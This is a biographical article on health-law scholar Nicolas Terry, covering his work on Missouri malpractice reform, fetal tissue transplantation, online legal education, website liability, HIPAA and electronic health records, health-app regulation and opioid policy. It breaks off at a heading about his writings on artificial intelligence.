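# Nicolas Terry: a career in health law and health information technology

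## Education, early posts and the years at Saint Louis University

Nicolas P. Terry is an English-born scholar of American health law. He taught at Saint Louis University until the end of 2011 and then at Indiana University, where he is now emeritus. His main subject is the law of health information technology, meaning the computer systems that record, move or analyse information about patients. He began writing about it in the 1990s, when medicine over the internet was new, and went on to cover electronic hospital records, smartphone apps and artificial intelligence. He usually wrote while a technology was still changing, so a good deal of his work is prediction, and readers can now check some of it against events.

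Terry's career is easier to follow with some knowledge of tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. A patient injured by a doctor's treatment sues in tort for medical malpractice. *The Law of Medical Malpractice in Missouri*, an older survey of that state's cases, describes malpractice as treatment that is unskilful or contrary to accepted rules and that injures the patient. A patient hurt by a defective product may instead bring a products liability claim, often under strict liability, which does not require showing that anyone was careless. The choice of claim can decide a case. Notes to the Missouri statutes on Justia, a legal information site, describe a 1994 suit over a defective implant in which the two-year time limit for malpractice claims did not bar the patient's claim, because that limit covers only claims that require fault.

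Tort law mostly applies after harm has occurred. The main safety controls that apply beforehand are device regulation, the federal review of medical devices, and licensure, each state's licensing of the people who practise medicine there. An electronic health record is a digital medical record that different providers can share. The privacy rules for these records come mainly from HIPAA, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. They bind health-care providers, insurers and their contractors but not most other holders of health data, a gap Terry came to focus on heavily.

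Terry earned a B.A. in law from Kingston Polytechnic, now Kingston University, in 1975 and an LL.M., a postgraduate law degree, from Cambridge in 1976, according to the author note in his *Missouri's Malpractice Concord* (1986). His first teaching post was in the law faculty at Exeter, according to IU McKinney School of Law's *Hall Center Welcomes Health Law Expert Nicolas Terry to the Faculty* (2012). By 1983 he was writing about Missouri law in the *St. Louis Bar Journal*. He was an associate professor at Saint Louis University by the spring of 1986 and a full professor by 1988.

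### Malpractice, products and fetal tissue

Missouri was rewriting its malpractice law in those years. Doctors and hospitals blamed juries and frivolous suits for the rising price of insurance. Patients' advocates blamed the profession's failure to police itself, and doubted that premiums had pushed up health costs as much as doctors claimed. In Missouri the two sides negotiated, though elsewhere they usually fought in public. The trial lawyers' association and a coalition of doctors, hospitals and osteopaths held three formal sessions in the autumn of 1985 and settled at the last. The lawyers gave way on joint and several liability, the rule that lets a plaintiff collect a whole award from one of several defendants. In return they got a four-year moratorium on further malpractice legislation and, just as important to them, the separation of malpractice from products liability, because they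 had feared an alliance of doctors and manufacturers.

The governor signed the resulting act on February 3, 1986, and Terry wrote his article about it in the three and a half weeks after its passage. Much of the article closely examines how the act was drafted. The act capped noneconomic damages, which compensate for pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life, at $350,000 per defendant, a figure linked to an index. A hospital and ten of its employees counted as one defendant, but a hospital and an independent physician counted as two, so a patient who won against both could recover up to $700,000 in noneconomic damages.

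The negotiators had not provided for a defendant from outside health care. Terry found four ways to read the act in a hypothetical case where a jury awards $10 million against a hospital and a drug manufacturer, finds each 50 percent at fault, and assigns $5 million of the total to noneconomic loss.

| Reading of the cap | Noneconomic damages | Who pays them |
|---|---|---|
| It covers the whole noneconomic award | $350,000 | Hospital and manufacturer, jointly |
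| It covers only the hospital's half | $2,850,000 | Manufacturer $2,500,000; hospital $350,000 |
| It covers only the hospital's half, but the plaintiff may collect everything from the hospital | $2,850,000 | Hospital, which recoups at best $1,425,000 from the manufacturer |
| It lapses when any defendant is not a health-care provider | $5,000,000 | Hospital and manufacturer, jointly |

He thought that all four readings had some support in the wording and that the second came closest to what the negotiators had meant. Under the third, the hospital would bear about four times its supposed limit.

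The act also dealt with licensure. Terry wrote that state boards seemed to pursue criminal and addicted doctors before incompetent ones, partly because they lacked the means to detect incompetence. Missouri now required hospitals to report disciplinary action to the licensing board and let the board quickly suspend dangerous doctors. He was not convinced that mandatory reporting would work, since New York already had it and the state's health commissioner still complained that hospitals did not report. He was more critical of a new rule requiring certain hospital doctors to carry $500,000 of insurance, because it left enforcement to hospitals, which had little reason to enforce it. If courts responded by holding hospitals liable for admitting uninsured doctors, the rule would make hospitals liable in the cases it was written for, where they would otherwise not be responsible.

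Terry expected the cap to survive an equal protection challenge. Missouri's judges would probably ask only whether a rational legislature could have believed there was a malpractice crisis, which is a much easier test to meet than whether there was one. He was less sure about a clause in the state constitution that guarantees a "certain remedy" for every injury. Judge Benton later heard a St. Louis malpractice case in which a cross-appeal challenged three of the 1986 provisions as unconstitutional. Terry took no side on whether the crisis was real. He wanted the legislature to use the moratorium to find out whether the act had any effect on premiums, and to include patients' groups and independent insurers in the discussions next time.

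In the same year he published a critique of malpractice arbitration, and "Stricter ProductsLiability" followed in the *Missouri Law Review* in 1987, according to the publication database ProQuest. Missouri's products liability law was unsettled at the time. In March 1986 Judge Billings had written for a divided Missouri Supreme Court in *Nesselrode v. Executive Beechcraft, Inc*, a strict liability suit against an aircraft maker, and a statutory definition of such claims took effect in July 1987. Terry's "Retreat and Reaction", on the Tort Reform Act, came out in 1988.

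His other early subject was bioethics. "Alas! Poor Yorick" (1986) compared how England and the United States regulated experiments on embryos and fetuses and the disposal of fetal remains. Two years later he turned to the transplantation of fetal cells, which researchers hoped might treat diabetes and Parkinson's disease. In March 1988 Robert Windom, the federal Assistant Secretary for Health, withheld approval for a government experiment that would have implanted tissue from induced abortions into Parkinson's patients.

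Terry (1988) argued in *Politics and Privacy* that most objections to fetal tissue transplants were really objections to abortion, and that opponents pressed the connection for strategic reasons. Every new statute on fetal remains or research gave the courts another chance to reconsider *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that then protected abortion. Supporters of transplantation needed to keep the two subjects apart politically, but in court they had to rely on the abortion cases.

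He also doubted that those cases would help them much. If a state banned abortions intended to supply tissue, it would be regulating the abortion decision, and *Roe* would apply. If it banned only the later transplant, *Roe* probably gave no direct protection, and challengers would have to rely on narrower grounds such as vagueness. Terry thought a vagueness challenge would be effortless against Missouri's new statute, which made a doctor's guilt depend on what the doctor knew about a woman's reasons for conceiving.

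He accepted that transplants and abortion were linked. Surgeons would care about the timing of an abortion and the freshness of the tissue, and might try to influence both. Demand could also exceed supply. The country had about 1.6 million induced abortions in 1985, but ten million diabetics, a tenth of whom needed insulin regularly, and at least half a million people with Parkinson's disease. He foresaw middlemen, and perhaps imports of tissue from poorer countries. He worried more about the exploitation of women and desperate patients than about any encouragement to abort.

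Terry proposed a temporary code of conduct. It would separate the staff who counsel and perform abortions from those who collect and transplant tissue, require the woman's consent, and randomise collection so that nobody could donate to a chosen person. It would also set protocols for judging tissue and criteria for fetal death. The code has no rule about payment, although commerce was the danger he rated highest. Federal law soon filled this gap when President Reagan signed an amendment in November 1988 that extended the ban on selling organs to fetal tissue, as a footnote in the article records. Terry meant the code only to buy time until it became clear whether laboratories could grow the cells instead. He wrote that hasty prohibitions would mostly fail because the technology was changing too quickly.

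### Legal computing and online law schools

Terry wrote about computers as a user before he wrote about their legal consequences. In 1990 he published a note in the *Journal of Legal Education* on moving cases from LEXIS, the commercial legal database, into the word processor WordPerfect, and he returned to the problem the next year in the trade magazine *Law Office Computing*. ProQuest lists at least seventeen of his pieces for the magazine in 1995 and 1996, a couple of them with co-authors. He compared two voice recognition programs, gave tips for moving to Windows, reviewed small laptops, complained about technical support and wrote about how to get on the internet. This was consumer journalism rather than scholarship, but it gave him practical experience with many of the machines. In 1996–97 he was Director of Legal Education at LEXIS-NEXIS, the company behind the database, according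 to a profile from the University of Louisville. His first articles on internet medicine followed within a few years.

Terry's longest statement of his views on computers in his own profession is *Bricks Plus Bytes* (2001), an essay on online legal education. He argued that law schools would have to become "click-and-brick", the e-commerce term for a business that trades both on the internet and from premises. He distinguished between two things that people tended to confuse. Distributive learning adds course pages, e-mail and online discussion to classes that students still attend in person. Distance education uses the computer as the main classroom, for students and teachers who are somewhere else. He expected the two to merge, a conclusion he called "not entirely happy".

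Critics argued that online teaching could not replace the face-to-face argument through which students become lawyers. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reportedly said she was uneasy about students who learn entirely at home, and mentioned Concord, an online law school in California. Terry replied that lawyers' own work was moving onto networks, that professors overestimate how much real discussion happens in their classrooms, and that students raised on instant messaging might not want what their teachers valued. He also said that computer-based methods had already proved effective in ordinary law schools. This last reply is his weakest, because he supports it with a general reference to an article on technology in legal education rather than a comparison of what students learned.

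Terry is more persuasive on accreditation. Most states let only graduates of schools accredited by the American Bar Association take the bar examination. The association's standards covered residence, buildings and library holdings, so a school that existed only online was bound to fail them. Concord charged $4,800 a year, roughly a quarter of the price of a traditional private school. Terry wrote that the standards arguably kept cheap competitors out of the market, which raised an antitrust question, and that it would become harder to defend them on grounds of quality as online schools cut costs and won accreditation from other bodies. He thought that if these schools could present themselves as the affordable route into the profession, some state supreme courts would soon stop requiring the association's approval.

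Law schools changed more slowly than Terry expected. Jaen and Miller (2022) report that only a handful offered an approved distance degree as of April 2022, and that an approved school could ordinarily grant no more than one-third of credits for distance study. A school that teaches up to a third of its degree online roughly fits the click-and-brick model he predicted. His predictions about technology were more accurate. Writing when 1.4 million American households had broadband, he predicted that most communication would be wireless by the end of the decade, that connections would be always on, and that people would take the network for granted like electricity.

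### Offices at Saint Louis

When the essay appeared, Terry was co-director of the law school's Center for Health Law Studies, a post he held from 2000 to 2008. The Center is the university's base for teaching and research in health law, and some of its professors also work in other health faculties. Johnson, a law professor there, held a second post in internal medicine at the medical school. Robert Gatter, who became co-director in January 2010, had a joint appointment in health management and policy, according to his curriculum vitae (2018). IU McKinney School of Law called the Center "top-ranked" when it hired Terry. As co-director, Terry wrote steadily on e-health. At Saint Louis he taught torts, products liability, health information technology, health care quality, and law and science.

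He was the school's Senior Associate Dean from 2008 to 2010 and held its Chester A. Myers professorship before he left. Over his career he has also been a Senior Fellow at Melbourne Law School and has taught as a visitor at the law schools of Iowa, Santa Clara, Washington University and Missouri's Columbia campus. He moved to Indiana University in January 2012.

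## Writings from Saint Louis on internet medicine and electronic records

In the late 1990s, hospitals, drug companies and individual doctors were putting up websites, and nobody knew how courts would respond if a visitor was harmed. CyberDocs, one of the early services, offered consultations by keyboard chat or video at any hour. Other sites gave general medical advice to readers no doctor had examined. In *Cyber-Malpractice*, Terry (1999) called this online activity "cybermedicine" to distinguish it from telemedicine, the older use of telephone and video links to bring care to places that lacked it. Terry focused on who could sue whom, while lawyers who wrote about telemedicine mostly discussed regulation and licensure.

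### Advice from a website

Terry assumed that courts would reason by analogy from ordinary medicine, and some existing rules applied easily to the web. Hospitals often avoid liability for doctors who practise there as independent contractors. By the 1990s, though, some courts held the hospital responsible if its advertising had led patients to believe that the doctor worked for it. In *Sword v. NKC Hospitals* (1996), an Indiana appeal court let a patient proceed against a hospital over an anaesthetist it did not employ, based entirely on evidence from brochures and other marketing. Terry thought websites would produce more such evidence. Extra pages cost almost nothing, and they tend to present a hospital and its doctors as a single service.

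Drug manufacturers had a stronger defence, the learned intermediary doctrine. Under it, a patient usually cannot sue a company for failing to warn her if the company adequately warned the prescribing doctor. Courts reason that the doctor stands between company and patient and weighs the risks for that particular person. They had made an exception for mass vaccination, where no doctor assesses the individual patient, and some had made another for contraceptive pills, where the woman largely chooses for herself. Terry argued that a company similarly bypasses the doctor when its website gives patients detailed information about a drug.

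Plaintiffs in Texas had already made a version of this argument over Norplant, a contraceptive implant, but a federal appeals court ruled against them in 1999. Later that year, New Jersey's highest court sided with the plaintiffs in *Perez v. Wyeth*, another Norplant case. Two years later, Terry wrote that direct advertising was "vaporizing" the doctrine. His claim was premature, because most states have kept it.

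The liability rules fitted advice sites worst. If a doctor takes on a patient online, ordinary malpractice law applies. But a site that only publishes advice has no patients, and people harmed by printed advice had nearly always lost in court. Readers of a mushroom encyclopedia who ate poisonous species could not recover from its publisher. Nor could a nursing student recover from the publisher of a textbook she had consulted before treating her constipation with a hydrogen peroxide enema. Products liability was unlikely to help either, since courts do not regard the ideas in a book as a product. They had made an exception for aeronautical charts, which pilots use much as they use a compass. That left express warranty, which would help a reader only if the site had guaranteed that its advice was accurate.

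Terry found two weaknesses in the publishers' position. First, many of these cases protected companies that had printed someone else's work, whereas operators of health sites often write their own. Second, judges had worried about liability to an unlimited and anonymous public, but an operator that records its visitors' symptoms and prescriptions can foresee who might come to harm. Terry called this "the penalty of personalization".

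The argument is ingenious, but foreseeability was not the only obstacle. In one case he discussed, a patient had dental work done after reading a dentist's book about the dangers of amalgam fillings. The Colorado court was willing to assume that the author could have foreseen some harm, but it still refused to impose a duty because of the burden on authors and the value of free debate. Personalisation does little to weaken that reasoning, although it might matter more where a site recommends something to one identified visitor.

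Terry proposed no new liability rule. He reviewed four ways in which sites were trying to limit their exposure, and he expected few of them to succeed soon:

- **Codes of conduct.** The Health On the Net Foundation let sites display its logo if they promised, among other things, to use qualified advisers and identify their sponsors. Terry thought the code would matter mainly as evidence of what careful sites customarily did.
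- **Disclaimers.** California's Supreme Court had refused in 1963 to enforce a waiver of negligence in a hospital admission form, and courts had followed it in nearly all later cases against health-care providers.
- **Zoning.** Some drug companies separated pages for doctors from pages for patients. One asked doctors for a password or a federal registration number, while another let anyone click through.
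- **Federal immunity.** Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects a site that carries information supplied by others. It does not protect a site from claims over advice it wrote itself.

The logos also raised a liability problem, which Terry discussed in "Rating the Raters" (2000). An organisation that endorses a site with inaccurate advice may increase the danger to people who trust the endorsement. He returned to the point the next year, citing a 1967 federal court ruling that Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing body, could be liable after a fire extinguisher it had approved exploded.

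### Privacy rules and medical error

The federal government issued its first privacy rules under HIPAA in December 2000. A year earlier the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the government, had estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. Terry (2001), in *An eHealth Diptych*, denied that protecting privacy conflicted with reducing errors, even though privacy restricts the flow of information and safer care depends on it.

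His argument starts from Congress's aim in the relevant part of HIPAA, which was mainly to make the industry exchange claims, bills and referrals in one standard electronic form. Administration may have taken up to a third of the roughly $1 trillion the country spent on health care each year, and Congress hoped to save at least a tenth of that cost. Freer exchange also creates privacy risks, which providers would otherwise have left patients to bear, so Congress provided for privacy rules too.

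Terry then predicted that hospitals would have to build connected systems to comply and, having paid for them, would look for other uses. Software could check a new prescription against a patient's other drugs or alert staff to a change in heart rate. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality estimated that computerised ordering could prevent 84 percent of errors in the dose, frequency and route of medicines. Terry added that software able to diagnose or override a doctor would raise questions about device regulation and unlicensed practice.

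Terry expected the same systems to improve the poor reporting of errors, because automatically tracking outcomes would make mistakes harder to leave out. A 1986 law required insurers, hospitals and licensing boards to report malpractice payments and disciplinary actions to a national data bank. Federal inspectors had found so little reporting by managed care organisations that he preferred to call it non-reporting. In July 2001 the main hospital accreditation body also began requiring hospitals to tell patients about unanticipated outcomes.

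Terry thought this would lead to more successful malpractice claims. Many injured patients never sue because they never learn of the mistake, and he expected better records to reduce the number of these "false negatives". He also expected records to affect how courts judge doctors. Juries usually hear from expert witnesses about what doctors customarily do, but hospital software would contain written clinical guidelines, and Terry believed that courts would come to rely on those instead. He compared this to how courts had stopped judging doctors by local custom once medical training became national and journals became widely available.

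Michelle Mello, a critic of using guidelines in this way, had pointed out that most doctors did not follow them. Guidelines therefore did not describe customary practice, and a court that enforced them would leave doctors less sure of what the law required. Terry replied that hospitals' systems would treat guidelines as correct whatever lawyers thought. This answers Mello only if the systems change what doctors do, because a guideline becomes customary practice once most doctors follow it.

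The federal privacy rules gave patients no right to sue over a breach. Terry expected lawyers to bring ordinary tort claims and use the rules to define the hospital's duty. A New York court had recently used state confidentiality statutes in this way, in a case about disclosures by a medical records clerk. He thought privacy claims might well become a routine part of malpractice complaints.

Terry was more prescriptive about consent. *Estate of Behringer v. Medical Center at Princeton* (1991) concerned a member of a hospital's medical staff who took an HIV test there and signed a consent form limiting the result to the doctor who ordered it. Hospital policy allowed staff to place results on the patient's chart without restricting who inside the hospital could see them, and the diagnosis soon became common knowledge. The court held that the hospital had breached its duty of confidentiality.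 Terry concluded that one signature on admission is inadequate, and that providers should discuss disclosure with patients again as new information enters the record.

Under the federal rules, by contrast, a patient would sign one general consent covering treatment, payment and the provider's operations, and the provider could turn away anyone who refused. The government dropped even this requirement in 2002, before providers had to comply with the rules.

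Terry anticipated the objection that much of the technology he described had little to do with HIPAA. He replied that visible privacy protections would make patients more confident about computerised health care in general, even though the rules covered only a fraction of it. This reply is weak, since it depends on patients trusting websites because of rules that, as he acknowledged in a footnote, would apply to very few sites offering medical advice.

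### Who controls a shared record

In April 2004 President Bush announced a plan to give most Americans electronic health records within ten years. His administration wanted regional networks that would later join into a national one, at an estimated cost of $400 billion, but would not require doctors to take part. Terry's forecast that HIPAA would start a wave of investment was not proving accurate. Doctors were still ambivalent, and the people who had to pay for the systems were mostly not the ones who would benefit.

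Terry examined the plan with Leslie Francis, a philosopher and law professor at the University of Utah. They thought two problems could make it fail, cost and lack of confidentiality. *Ensuring the Privacy and Confidentiality of Electronic Health Records* (Terry and Francis, 2006) is about the second. Terry had called the federal privacy rules laudable in 2001, but he and Francis now called them "as sieve-like as they are incomprehensible".

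According to the article's abstract, which the blogger Dissent (2008) reposted, a national system would "fundamentally alter" the relationships between patients and physicians. The change would come from sharing records, which lets a record follow a patient across the country and lets researchers search millions of records for patterns of disease. Sharing also means that a false entry will keep influencing later treatment, and that people the patient never had in mind can read what she told one doctor. Terry and Francis predicted that patients who distrusted the system would opt out or hide things from their doctors, and that doctors who feared for their professional standards or their own liability would write less down.

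Suppose a woman is treated for depression at a small clinic that keeps its own electronic files. Her doctor and the clinic's staff can read them. Her insurer receives the information it needs to pay the claim, and public health authorities, the police or a court may obtain information in circumstances defined by federal rules.

The clinic then joins a regional network. A surgeon in another city who treats her broken wrist can open the record and read about the depression. HIPAA generally limits disclosures to the minimum necessary, but this limit doesn't apply to disclosures for treatment, so it doesn't restrict the surgeon to the relevant pages. Once the region joins a national network, providers anywhere may have access. Researchers may search the record along with many other records, and companies may try to combine it with other data and sell the result. The patient has little or no part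 in this sharing.

Terry and Francis would change the default to give patients full control over their personal information, with very limited exceptions, so the woman could keep the surgeon from seeing her depression. But the surgeon might then prescribe a painkiller that interacts badly with her antidepressant, which is the kind of mistake that shared records are supposed to prevent. They accepted that protecting patients' autonomy might require a system that was less complete and less able to exchange data. This was a considerable change from 2001, when Terry argued that privacy and quality of care hardly conflicted.

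They defended this choice on practical grounds, arguing that a record cannot be truly complete if patients do not trust it. Their evidence that patients and doctors were sceptical came from the medical literature, opinion polls, experience in Britain and elsewhere, and their own conversations. There had also been a run of thefts, including one of backup data on 365,000 home-care and hospice patients in Oregon and Washington. They conceded that a rational policymaker might dismiss such incidents as statistically insignificant, but replied that public perception could still damage the system. That is plausible, though it leaves open how many sceptical patients withhold information from doctors. If few do, the case for patient control rests mainly on the principle that the information is the patient's to share, rather than on better care.

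The administration saw privacy mostly as a problem of differing state laws. Terry and Francis thought the more basic problem was the design of the system. In another essay, Terry distinguished laws that restrict the collection of health information from laws that restrict its disclosure. HIPAA mainly restricts disclosure and does little to limit collection, so its protection depends heavily on what happens after a large amount of data has been collected.

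Terry and Tracy Gunter had compared American and Australian record systems in 2005. Terry and Francis now discussed two less ambitious alternatives to a national network. One was the Continuity of Care Record, a standard format for exporting information from one provider's system for use by another. The other was the personal health record, a database that patients collect and maintain themselves. Its backers expected more interest after the hurricanes of 2005, when people worried about losing paper files. Both designs might prevent fewer errors and be less useful for research than a national system.

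A personal health record gives patients control but also makes them responsible for keeping it accurate, and HIPAA did not usually bind the companies that stored it. Terry returned to these products in "Personal Health Records" (2009) and asked whether they were shifting costs and risks to consumers.

Congress abandoned the purely market-led approach in the same year by passing the HITECH Act, which paid doctors and hospitals to use electronic records, and adoption spread widely. According to *Data-Rich and Knowledge-Poor*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, insurers, suppliers of record systems and other data firms now aggregate, analyse and sell the information, much as Terry and Francis had feared. Academic medical researchers, who were supposed to be among the main beneficiaries, have struggled to get enough of it for large-scale studies.

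## Indiana University and the Hall Center for Law and Health

Terry joined Indiana University's law school in Indianapolis on January 1, 2012. He took up the Hall Render professorship and began running the school's Hall Center for Law and Health, which bears the names of William and Christine Hall, jointly with David Orentlicher, who had been there since 1995. Terry's predecessor, Eleanor Kinney, had retired in June 2011 after founding the Center and leading it for 24 years, according to IU McKinney School of Law.

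### The Center and the law firm

The Center runs the school's health law teaching and researches health policy. IU McKinney's *Hall Center Celebration Day Shines Spotlight on Donors, Students* (2021) mentions more than 30 courses, a certificate for law students, several joint degrees, and a master's in health law, policy and bioethics.

The chair takes its name from Hall Render, an Indianapolis law firm that specialises in health care. William Hall founded the firm in 1967 while he was general counsel to the state's hospital association, and he later funded the professorship. Kinney, who held the chair when Hall died in 2004, recalled in *William Snyder Hall*, her memorial to him, that he called her "my professor" and used to phone or write with advice. Hall died before Terry took the chair, but the firm stayed close to the Center. Its partners gave $200,000 in 2011. Carlson (2011) reported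 in *Hall Render Gift Supports Health Law Education* that John Render, one of the partners, admitted to a "slightly ulterior motive", which was that the firm wanted to keep recruiting the best graduates.

Terry, who had often written about how patients might sue hospitals, now held a chair funded by a hospital lawyer. The connection does not seem to have inhibited him much, although most of the new rules he later proposed would have applied to technology companies rather than hospitals.

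Terry became the Center's executive director between November 2014 and March 2015. IU McKinney's *Professor Nicolas Terry Appointed to Federal Advisory Committee* (2014), dated November 19, gives his old title, and its *Professor Terry's Article on Obama Administration's Privacy Bill* (2015), dated March 13, gives the new one. He still held the post in December 2023, though apparently with a break, since Daniel Orenstein, a visiting assistant professor, was interim director in the spring of 2021.

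According to the University of Louisville, his courses at Indiana included an introduction to health law and policy, healthcare quality and safety, and health information technology and privacy. While he was co-director, the law school gave secondary appointments to Eric Meslin, who directed the university's bioethics centre, and Ross Silverman, a professor of public health. Both later worked with him on public health questions. The Center and its student-edited journal, the *Indiana Health Law Review*, held a conference on neuroscience and the law of injury, capacity and illness. In 2015, Hall Render and IU Health, a hospital system, each endowed a scholarship for joint-degree students. It is hard to tell how much of this Terry brought about himself.

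### The podcast and advisory work

In September 2012 Terry became a permanent contributor to Bill of Health, a blog run by Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center. In February 2015 he started a podcast, "The Week in Health Law", with Frank Pasquale, then a law professor at the University of Maryland. In *'The Week in Health Law' Podcast*, Terry (2015) described each episode as a discussion roughly as long as a commute. The first episode covered medical apps, comparisons of nursing homes, data breaches and health supplements.

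Guests were often other law professors with new work to discuss. Nicholas Bagley spent most of the sixteenth episode discussing his forthcoming paper on medicine as a public calling. He wrote in *This Week in Health Law Podcast* that the podcast was already getting "a ton of listeners". On one day, January 26, 2016, it ranked 24th in the narrow iTunes category of government and organisations. Terry was still regularly hosting the podcast in 2020.

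Terry began advising the federal government in November 2014, when he joined the Consumer Workgroup of the Health IT Policy Committee, which advised the Department of Health and Human Services. The group made recommendations on how health information technology could help patients and their families manage care. He was still a member in July 2016. He also served on the advisory board of Patient Privacy Rights, a nonprofit.

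On February 25, 2016, Terry attended a White House summit on precision medicine, the effort to fit treatment to a patient's genes, surroundings and habits. President Obama joined a panel that touched on data collection, privacy and security. Terry then took part in a closed session with other privacy experts, White House technology staff and officials from several agencies. Afterwards he praised the president as well informed on a very technical subject and willing to listen, according to IU McKinney's *Professor Terry Attends Precision Medicine Initiative Summit* (2016).

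### Testimony on health apps

Terry testified before a House subcommittee on July 13, 2016, alongside a dermatologist, a neurologist and representatives of three companies. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Disrupter Series* (2017) contains the transcript. He told the members that "regulation versus innovation" was a poor way to think about health apps, because the law regulated some too heavily and others hardly at all. He was most concerned about apps that patients use without going through a doctor, since the traditional controls on safety, quality and confidentiality depend on professionals.

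The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had said it would leave most apps alone, but apps that diagnosed patients or recommended treatment still faced the full regulatory process. Terry argued that this deterred responsible developers, while the agency lacked the capacity to pursue the many "industry minnows" selling apps without the approval they seemed to need. These sellers often added a notice saying the app was only for information or entertainment.

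He asked for clearer rules and a form of review suited to products that developers constantly revise. When Susan Brooks, an Indiana congresswoman, asked how to classify apps, he suggested that device regulation no longer cover categories that had proved free of risk, and perhaps that it treat apps that diagnose differently from apps that recommend treatment. He said it would take "smarter people than myself" to resolve the mismatch between slow regulation and fast-changing software. That December, Congress removed some wellness and administrative software from the legal definition of a device, a change already under discussion before he testified.

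Diane Johnson of Johnson & Johnson agreed that uncertainty about the rules was harmful, but thought it hurt companies of one to three people most. This complicates Terry's account, in which small sellers were mainly the problem. Both could be right if unclear rules deter careful small developers and leave the market to careless ones.

Terry regarded the risk that even a safe app may not work as a matter of consumer protection. He supported the Federal Trade Commission, which had demanded reliable scientific evidence from companies that claimed their apps could detect melanoma or improve eyesight, and he wanted it to have enough resources to stop "mobile health snake oil" from drowning out better products. Laura Ferris, the dermatologist, who had tested four skin cancer apps, explained that false reassurance can let a curable melanoma become fatal. Terry accepted that some apps might be too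 risky to offer directly to patients, but he did not want to treat all apps alike. He said he would welcome a watch that could warn him of a heart attack and signal his car to pull over.

His largest request concerned privacy. Most apps for patients were in what he called a "HIPAA-free zone". He gave the example of a patient using an app from an app store to download her electronic health record. HIPAA still covers the hospital's copy, but the identical copy on her phone is almost unregulated. If she adds readings from a fitness tracker and sends the file back to her doctor, there are two more copies, again under different rules. Terry said he could not explain this to a patient.

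Terry asked Congress for a federal law that would protect health information wherever it was held. He thought that, until such a law passed, an agency that could make hospitals release data to patients should also be able to protect the data afterwards. He compared this to the "Pottery Barn rule", the saying that customers who break something in a shop have bought it.

Bettina Experton, whose company made an app for carrying medical records, thought technology had largely solved the problem. Her app kept data encrypted on the patient's own phone, so a thief would have to break into millions of phones instead of one server. Terry doubted that the data would stay there, because sharing and analysing it would eventually move it to the cloud. Encryption also does not stop a less scrupulous developer from selling what its app collects. Jan Schakowsky, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, cited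 a study in which 80 percent of diabetes apps had no privacy policy. Congress considered general privacy bills in 2022 and 2024 but passed neither.

### Opioids

In spring 2015, HIV spread through Scott County in southern Indiana among people who injected the painkiller Opana. Terry, Meslin and Silverman discussed the state's response on a panel that April, as IU McKinney's *Professor Terry, Hall Center Affiliates Discuss Indiana HIV Outbreak* (2015) records. Indiana University later committed $50 million to research on addiction in the state. Terry joined the programme's scientific leadership, ran its grants on law and policy, and helped lead the team that wrote a report on the best legal responses to the crisis.

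Terry presented some of this work at a Senate Special Committee on Aging hearing on May 23, 2018, and his statement appears in the committee's *Preventing and Treating Opioid Misuse Among Older Americans* (2019). He thought efforts to reduce the supply of prescription opioids were useful but inadequate. He asked for more support for syringe exchanges and other ways of reducing harm, sustained spending on treatment, and the removal of legal obstacles, including poorly coordinated federal privacy laws. At the time, addiction treatment records had stricter protection than HIPAA gave to other records, which could make it harder for a patient's doctors to work together. This was an unusual complaint for Terry, who usually asked for more privacy law.

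Much of his evidence concerned the lack of coordination in health care. An older person with an addiction often has several other illnesses and takes several drugs, and no one may be responsible for all of their care. Terry's model was the Ryan White program for people with HIV, which fills gaps between other services and pays when no one else will. He also wanted states to have more freedom to experiment with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. States could already get waivers from its rules if their plans did not raise federal costs, and he suggested dropping that condition for projects on addiction and mental health. He was wary of waivers that added paperwork or premiums, because people with addictions might lose their coverage.

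Terry also warned against cutting prescriptions too far. Nearly half of older Americans had chronic pain, and some had taken opioids for a decade or more. If doctors refused to keep prescribing them, these patients might suffer or turn to illegal drugs. Charles Pattavina, an emergency doctor from Maine, told the committee about a nursing home resident whose family believed she was in untreated pain. Staff revived her from an apparent overdose and strongly suspected that relatives had given her a street drug. This was a single, unconfirmed case, and the evidence of overprescribing was firmer. Federal investigators had found half a million Medicare patients receiving opioids well above the recommended amounts, and 36 percent of them were 65 or older. Terry acknowledged that there was little research on opioid misuse among the elderly and called for more research.

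He told the senators that the prescribing crisis was largely a product of the health system's fragmentation. He returned to this argument in a 2019 conference paper, "Healthcare as a Structural Determinant of the Opioid Crisis". It also helps to explain his doubts about the lawsuits that states, cities and counties were bringing against drug companies. According to Newswise, he thought the suits were understandable, but slower and less likely to succeed than federal spending on the social conditions behind addiction. The suits have since produced settlements worth more than $50 billion, so he probably underestimated them, although the companies are paying much of the money over many years.

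In 2023 Terry and colleagues at Indiana worked with Temple University's Center for Public Health Law Research on a new model for American drug policy. The Foundation for Opioid Response Efforts supported the project, which identified 84 opportunities for reform at the federal, state and local levels, according to IU McKinney's *News Story Highlights Professor Terry's Work on Opioid Crisis Response* (2023). The experts called their approach "whole-of-government", meaning that agencies at the same level should follow a common policy and the three levels of government should not undermine one another.

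### COVID-19 and retirement

Terry made a similar argument about the pandemic in a spring 2020 essay for the *Journal of Law and the Biosciences*, writing that COVID-19 had exposed deep flaws in American health care. He discussed the growing number of people without insurance, the greater importance of Medicaid and the problems of relying on private companies, according to IU McKinney's *Professor Terry Looks at Lessons Already Learned in COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020).

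By 2022 Terry was writing about tort law again. Many people had predicted a surge in lawsuits over COVID-19, and states had passed laws giving potential defendants limited immunity. In "The Pathology (and Politics) of Liability Shields", a post for Bill of Health, Terry observed that the lawsuits had not come but the immunity laws had multiplied. He saw no apparent causal link between the two, according to IU McKinney's *Professor Terry Examines 'Pathology' of COVID Liability Shields* (2022). Some of the laws may still have discouraged claims, but this is hard to measure because nobody counts the suits that lawyers decline to bring. The episode resembled the one he had studied in Missouri in 1986, when a legislature restricted claims in response to a crisis whose existence was disputed.

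In November 2021 Terry joined the board of ChangeLab Solutions, a nonprofit that uses law and policy to reduce health inequalities. He was still Hall Render Professor and executive director of the Center in December 2023. He had probably given up the chair by September 16, 2024, when IU McKinney (2024) introduced Priscilla Thomas-Keith, a former general counsel of the public health corporation in Indianapolis, as visiting Hall Render Professor and the Center's interim associate director. By the end of 2025 IU McKinney listed Terry as Hall Render Professor of Law Emeritus.

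## Writings from Indiana on health data, apps and artificial intelligence

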